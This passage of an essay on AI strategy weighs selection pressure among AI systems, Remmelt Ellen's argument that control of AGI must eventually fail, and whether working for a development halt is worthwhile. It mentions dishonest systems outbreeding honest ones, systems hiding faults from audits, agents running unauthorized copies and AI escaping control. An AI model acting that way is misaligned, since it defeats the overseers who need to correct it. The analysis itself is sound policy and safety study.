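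Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least against locusts. He was uneasy about this, because a power able to stop anyone from creating such agents could also stop people from learning, experimenting or disagreeing with it. He also wondered whether a world of locusts would be as empty as it sounds, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with such intelligence.

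A commenter gave an 80 percent chance that defenders would mostly have the advantage in space, so that locusts couldn't take what others already held. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by about a fifth on average. Carlsmith said he often meets this sort of confidence and doesn't share it. The question may also be less urgent than it looks, because selection can favour locusts only after something creates them, and people have some control over that as long as they decide which AI systems to build.

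### Early choices that last

People's earlier decisions can still have effects after those people lose influence. In Harris's tree of designs, every system descends from the first one, and a lineage that goes down one branch can't reach the designs on another. If one system in each generation has better long-run prospects than all the others, almost every later system will eventually descend from it. Pilgrim and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when the descendants of one founder took over most of their populations. The people who choose the first AI systems that do most AI research could therefore affect later systems more than regulators who write much stricter rules ten years afterwards.

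An early choice lasts only if successors inherit it and competition doesn't gradually eliminate it. If 1 percent of systems were dishonest and left 5 percent more successors than honest ones, they would make up half the population after about 94 generations, or about four days if each generation took an hour.

Early rules may outlast early designs, because they can determine who is allowed to copy AI systems, who owns them and who can switch them off. A law that made every AI system belong to a person or company would be easy to pass while no AI owned anything, but much harder once millions of agents had their own money and people depended on them. Jedlička includes lock-in among the social processes that could redirect AI's development. Because lock-in can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one, there is reason to lock in as little as possible except people's ability to change their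 minds.

### The argument that control must eventually fail

Remmelt Ellen, who has written about AI risk for years, goes much further than Bostrom. He argues that no method of control could keep AGI safe in the long run, however friendly the first systems were. He developed the argument with his mentor, Forrest Landry, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AGI will be machinery that learns, and that can maintain and replace its own parts without people.
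2. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help them survive or get copied will become more common, whether or not any AI intends this.
3. Machines can thrive in conditions that kill people. They don't need oxygen, for example, and they tolerate a wider range of temperatures and pressures.
4. A control system can detect and correct only a tiny portion of the effects that machines have on the world, while selection acts on all of them.
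5. Given enough time, selection will therefore change the planet to suit machines, and people will die out.

Ellen compares the search for safe AGI to the search for a perpetual motion machine, which clever people pursued for centuries before physicists understood why it couldn't work.

He also lists five things that control has to keep doing, which together describe how people could try to constrain selection:

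1. Sense what the machines and their surroundings are doing.
2. Model how these affect each other.
3. Simulate what will happen next.
4. Compare the predicted effects with what people need to stay safe.
5. Correct the machines' behaviour before the harm occurs.

Each of these tasks has limits. Sensors miss things, and nobody can fully simulate a program that will learn from data it hasn't yet received. Ellen contrasts AGI with aircraft, which people can select to suit human needs because people produce them. This suggests a sixth constraint, probably the most practical, which is to keep mines, chip factories and power stations from running without people.

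The second step is sound. Even Boudry accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works as well in computers as in living things. His and Friederich's comparison with domestication doesn't apply to Ellen's machinery, which no longer needs people. Much therefore depends on the first step, which AGI in the usual sense doesn't guarantee. An AI could match people at nearly all cognitive work and still rely on them to mine copper and repair power lines.

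The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air, because it needs to measure only the temperature. Control over selection likewise only has to remove harmful variants faster than they multiply. If a harmful variant leaves 1.2 successors each generation, removing 17 percent of them makes it die out. If it leaves 1,000, control has to remove more than 99.9 percent. Success depends on how fast harmful variants spread and how easily people or their machines can recognize them, and we can't infer either from the small share of effects under control.

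Cancer shows that selection can be restrained, but not always permanently. A cell that divides without limit has an advantage over its neighbours, yet the human body, with its trillions of cells, usually prevents a fatal cancer for decades. Its defences eventually fail in many people, and cancer causes about one in six deaths. But children don't normally inherit their parents' tumours, because each child starts from a single cell. Developers could copy this by regularly replacing their AI systems with verified originals, although this would discard anything useful the systems had learned.

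Critics have told Ellen that an AI society might guard against its own drift, for example with many independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once. He replies that such safeguards work for aircraft software, where conditions are stable, but not for machines that keep learning to do new things. This is a good reason to expect some failures, but it doesn't show that disaster is certain. Disaster would be certain only if the yearly risk didn't shrink quickly enough, and a sufficiently capable AI might be much better than people at reducing that risk.

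Ellen is right that nobody has proved long-term control possible, and this matters more for a technology that could kill everyone than for one that people can test and repair. He concludes that people should never come close to building AGI. Someone who thinks control is difficult but not impossible could draw a weaker conclusion from the same argument, that people should keep machines dependent on them for as long as they can, because selection becomes much harder to influence once machines can build their successors without human help.

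## Whether an unlikely halt is still worth working for

Even if Morse is right that a halt is unrealistic, his advice to study other futures follows only if effort spent on a halt would achieve less than the same effort spent elsewhere. The probability of a halt is weak evidence about that.

### Three meanings of "unrealistic"

Calling a halt unrealistic can mean that it is impossible, that it is unlikely under present politics, or that it is unlikely whatever anyone does. Morse didn't say which he meant.

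A halt that accounts for every hidden chip on Earth is probably impossible, so it isn't worth years of anyone's work. Campaigning for a halt that would stay unlikely however many people worked for it is nearly as poor a use of time. But if a halt is unlikely mainly because of what American and Chinese leaders believe in 2026, work that might change their minds could be very valuable.

In November 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. Four years later the two superpowers signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that type, with inspectors at each other's sites. A forecaster in 1983 would have had good reason to call such a treaty unrealistic. Its signing shows that an outcome can be unlikely because of political conditions that later change. But one success doesn't show that such hopes usually come true, and the United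 States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

Trump's opposition to an AI halt might likewise end after a serious accident, or when he leaves office. Present politics make a halt unlikely, but as training gets cheaper, it could become unlikely no matter what anyone does.

### What the effort is worth

Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and some effort would raise the chance of a halt from 1 to 2 percent. That effort would cut the overall risk by 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 points. The same effort directed at futures without a halt would have to cut the risk in those futures by about 0.2 points to match it.

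More generally, let *p* be the present chance of a halt, Δ*p* the amount by which the effort raises it, *B* the number of points by which a halt cuts the risk, and *r* the number of points by which the same effort could cut the risk if there is no halt. Working for a halt is better when

Δ*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *r*

The present chance of a halt hardly affects the result. If the effort raised it from 20 to 21 percent, it would still be worth 0.2 points, and the alternative would have to cut the risk by 0.25 points instead of 0.202. The other estimates matter far more. The table shows what the effort is worth, in points of risk:

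| Rise in the chance of a halt | Halt cuts risk by 5 points | By 20 points | By 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 points | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 point | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The largest value is 800 times the smallest. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much the effort would achieve, which hardly anyone in this debate tries to estimate.

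Morse could reply that a low chance of a halt suggests effort will achieve little. He would be partly right. If a campaign raises the odds of a halt by a tenth, a 1 percent chance becomes about 1.1 percent, while a 50 percent chance becomes about 52.4 percent, a gain 24 times as large. His forecast is therefore a reason to expect less from a campaign, but it can't replace an estimate of the campaign's effect.

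The 20 points are also a net figure, so they have to account for halts that collapse after a few years and officials who abuse their powers. Campaigns can also backfire. If the same effort adds a 0.5 percent chance that only the United States stops, and a halt by the United States alone would raise the risk by 10 points, the value of the effort falls from 0.2 to 0.15 points.

Preparing for a halt may achieve more than campaigning for one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an accident in the next few years makes both governments want to stop. Suppose also that their attempt would have a 5 percent chance of success without preparation, and a 15 percent chance with trained inspectors and a register of chips. Preparation then raises the overall chance of a halt by 3 percentage points. If a halt would lower risk by 20 points, preparation lowers it by 0.6 points on average, even if it persuades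 nobody to stop before the accident.

All these numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a halt would do little good can reasonably put its benefit near zero. But concluding that we should attend to other futures because a halt is unrealistic also requires assuming that effort can't make a halt much more likely, and Morse doesn't argue for that assumption.

### Whether saying so makes it so

People who call restraint unrealistic may also make it less likely. If the rivals are in a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to, officials have a reason to race when every expert tells them the other side will never stop. The experts can then point to the race as proof.

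A forecast that a halt is unlikely can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose a halt has a 10 percent chance if officials consider it possible and a 2 percent chance if experts persuade them that it is hopeless. An expert who forecasts 2 percent will be right, partly because the forecast helped persuade officials that a halt was hopeless.

Many Americans do not expect the development of superhuman AI to be stopped. The consultancy Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 64 percent of adults wanted it never developed, or developed only once it was shown to be safe and controllable. Yet 67 percent expected developers to build it, and only 23 percent expected anything to prevent it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI and that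 it was "going to evolve".

This doesn't show that pessimism causes inaction. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were also more likely to expect superhuman AI (77 percent, against 54 percent of those who knew least), so their pessimism may be well informed. The effect of pessimism also depends on who expresses it, since a president's remark that nobody will ever slow down might influence the Chinese government, while a comment on LessWrong has almost no effect on it.

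Forecasters shouldn't try to encourage people by exaggerating the chance of a treaty. They can say what the chance depends on, for example, that a halt is very unlikely unless both governments accept inspectors, and somewhat likely if they do.

The reply to the self-fulfilment objection is that plans relying on an agreement leave people unprepared if it never comes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with a halt and 30 percent without one. Suppose also that a movement raises the chance of a halt from 2 to 10 percent, but only by drawing people away from other safety work, which raises the risk without a halt to 33 percent. The overall risk then rises from 29.6 to 30.7 percent, even though a halt is five times as likely. The movement lowers the overall risk only if the loss of other safety work adds less than about 1.8 points to the risk without a halt.

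This is a good argument against relying on a treaty alone, but it is no reason to give up on one, since a government can pay for both inspectors and safety research.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The best-known sign that the politics might be changing is a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

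*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who seldom agree on other issues. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

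The signatories didn't all read the statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the institute had proposed in 2023. The statement doesn't specify a threshold that inspectors could measure or who would enforce the prohibition. These omissions probably made it easier for both Bannon and Rice to sign, but negotiators would have to settle both points.

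Signing also requires very little of people, but the coalition has lasted. In September 2026 Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders headlined a forum in Washington on controlling AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. By then Sanders also had a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. This is more than supporters of a halt had in 2023, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted a prohibition.

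### What pollsters asked

Polls show wide support for caution, but support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. The main results come from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and press reports of two September 2026 polls. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers Politico's poll, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* covers Quinnipiac University's.

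| Poll | What people had to choose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban, for the time being, on building AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
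| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Pausing, slowing down, keeping the present pace or speeding up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |

Support for the same ban fell 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. That seems right, and it fits the Quinnipiac finding that more people wanted to slow AI down than to pause it.

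The ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey covered anything more powerful than existing systems. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8 percent disagreed. Taken literally, this is close to what the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted. A halt at superintelligence may therefore be much more popular than a halt at today's level. However, the question didn't mention any downside of waiting, and it is easy to agree with a statement that sounds sensible.

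Campaigners can also overstate these results. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure apparently comes from the Bryson Gillette survey, published by his institute, in which only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible. But the other 95 percent include people who weren't sure and about 11 percent who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. A fairer measure is the 64 percent who opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent wanted it never developed and 34 percent wanted proof of safety first.

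A treaty would need public support for working with other countries. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether the United States should develop shared safety standards with other countries, after telling them that opponents feared this would slow American progress while China carried on without restrictions. Fifty-five percent supported the idea and 26 percent opposed it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. Many people evidently want both shared standards and continued competition, which fits a limited agreement better than an American halt.

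Support for slowing down isn't new. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports an earlier finding that 72 percent of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. In the Quinnipiac poll, a combined 77 percent favored pausing or slowing it. The questions differ, but opinion on the pace of AI has probably changed less than the news of 2026 suggests. But people have become gloomier about AI in general. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, up 11 points in a year.

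Popular policies often fail. Most Americans have favoured background checks on all gun buyers for years, but Congress hasn't required them. Guns divide the parties, whereas researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a striking lack of partisan division over AI, so either party might still take up the issue. On this evidence, mandatory testing and slower development look politically feasible in the United States, while a halt at today's level would probably need a shock. None of these polls covers public opinion in China.

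### Aguirre's case for refusing AGI

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human* and who also runs the Future of Life Institute, agrees with Morse about much of the problem. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he says that no country in a race feels able to stop alone. He thinks such a race can end in only four ways:

1. An agreement or an outside force stops it.
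2. One side builds powerful AGI first and uses it to stop the others.
3. The rivals destroy each other's ability to race.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre expects the second way to provoke an attack before anyone wins, because a nuclear power wouldn't wait for a rival to disempower it. The third is a catastrophic war. In the fourth, either the AI systems escape control or hostile states each command one, which he thinks also leads to war. That leaves stopping the race. In terms of the earlier formula, he believes a halt would do enormous good and effort spent on a future without a halt would achieve little, so even a small chance of one is worth pursuing.

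His list leaves out a race that slows enough for safety work to catch up. He also concludes too quickly that several hostile states with powerful AI would go to war, since nuclear rivals have avoided a direct war of that kind for decades. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously should still worry about racing, but has more reason to spend effort on futures without a halt.

In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes forbidding only systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could keep building what he calls Tool AI, which has one or two of these features, such as a program that plays Go very well and does nothing else. More autonomous tools would need a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already work this way on other dangerous machines. They can prove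 such things about short programs, but proving them about a large AI model is far beyond what they can do now, and Aguirre admits that the plan is very ambitious.

He argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Doctors and scientists could use narrow tools to find cures, though more slowly. If AGI turned out to offer something that tools couldn't, people could build it later, once it was safe, and "almost everyone" would still benefit. If they rush and it goes wrong, they may not get a second chance.

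This asymmetry is real, but Aguirre understates the harm of waiting. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million, or 7 percent of the people now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. If AGI would have prevented half of those deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 3.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting only people alive today. A 20-point cut would easily justify the delay, but a 2-point cut would not unless future generations also count.

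Tool AI has also become harder to distinguish from other AI since Aguirre wrote. He said that people stay closely involved in most current systems, which doesn't fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Customers can also turn a general model into an agent themselves, so governments would have to regulate how people use models as well as how developers train them. Aguirre's plan needs the same inspectors and foreign cooperation as other halts, but companies should find it easier to accept because it leaves them a large legal market.

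### Comparing the strategies

There are more options than a halt and the mixed futures that Morse recommends. Each strategy depends on something that could turn out to be false:

| Strategy | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a halt | Both governments may someday want one, and inspectors could then enforce it | They refuse even after a grave accident, or dangerous training becomes cheap enough to hide |
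| Pace the frontier | Extra time makes AI safer | Safety research achieves no more when development slows, or companies move the fastest work out of sight |
| Keep a lead | The leader will use its margin to be careful | The margin grows and the leader keeps hurrying, or spies steal its best model |
| Deter rivals | Spies would notice a dash in time, and rivals would believe the threat | A government learns of a breakthrough only afterwards, or sabotage sets off a war |
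| Accept the course of technology | Nobody can change what arrives, or much change when | Capable countries decline a hugely profitable AI system for years |
| Shape selection | People will control which systems spread for long enough to matter | Systems that hide their faults keep winning despite audits, or agents pay for their own copies |

Some of this evidence would arrive too late to help, because if deterrence or keeping a lead fails, the failure may be the catastrophe. Pacing is easier to test, because Anthropic could report after its delay what its safety researchers learned in those weeks. Accepting the technological course, as the founders of Mechanize recommend, is the hardest strategy to refute, because its defenders can always say that a refusal only postponed the technology. It is also the only strategy in the table that gives people almost nothing to do if it is wrong.

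People who disagree about strategy can still support the same measures. A register of who holds advanced chips would be the starting point for a verified halt. It would also help regulators enforce a slower pace, customs officers catch smugglers, and investigators find machines on which agents are running unauthorized copies. It would support deterrence by showing where a rival's computing power is, but governments may hesitate to share their registers for the same reason. They could build national registers first and exchange them only under a treaty.

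Incident reporting is similarly useful. Regulators would catch more faults, so careless systems would spread less easily, and researchers would learn from failures at other companies. Honest reports might also help governments judge whether a halt was necessary. Companies will hide incidents if every report leads to a lawsuit. American aviation partly solved this problem in the 1970s with confidential reporting that protects pilots from some penalties for unintentional mistakes. Protecting whistleblowers would help as well. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 69 percent of voters supported a bill to do so.

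Other measures help one strategy at the expense of another. Developers who speed up to extend a lead leave less time for safety work. Releasing models openly spreads power but makes a later halt much harder. Sabotage may delay a rival, but it gives the rival a reason to hide its data centres from inspectors.

Export controls on chips could help secure an agreement if the United States is willing to relax them in return for inspections, but they make one less likely if it intends to keep them whatever China does. An American president who wanted to trade them away would also have to persuade voters, 64 percent of whom supported such controls in June.
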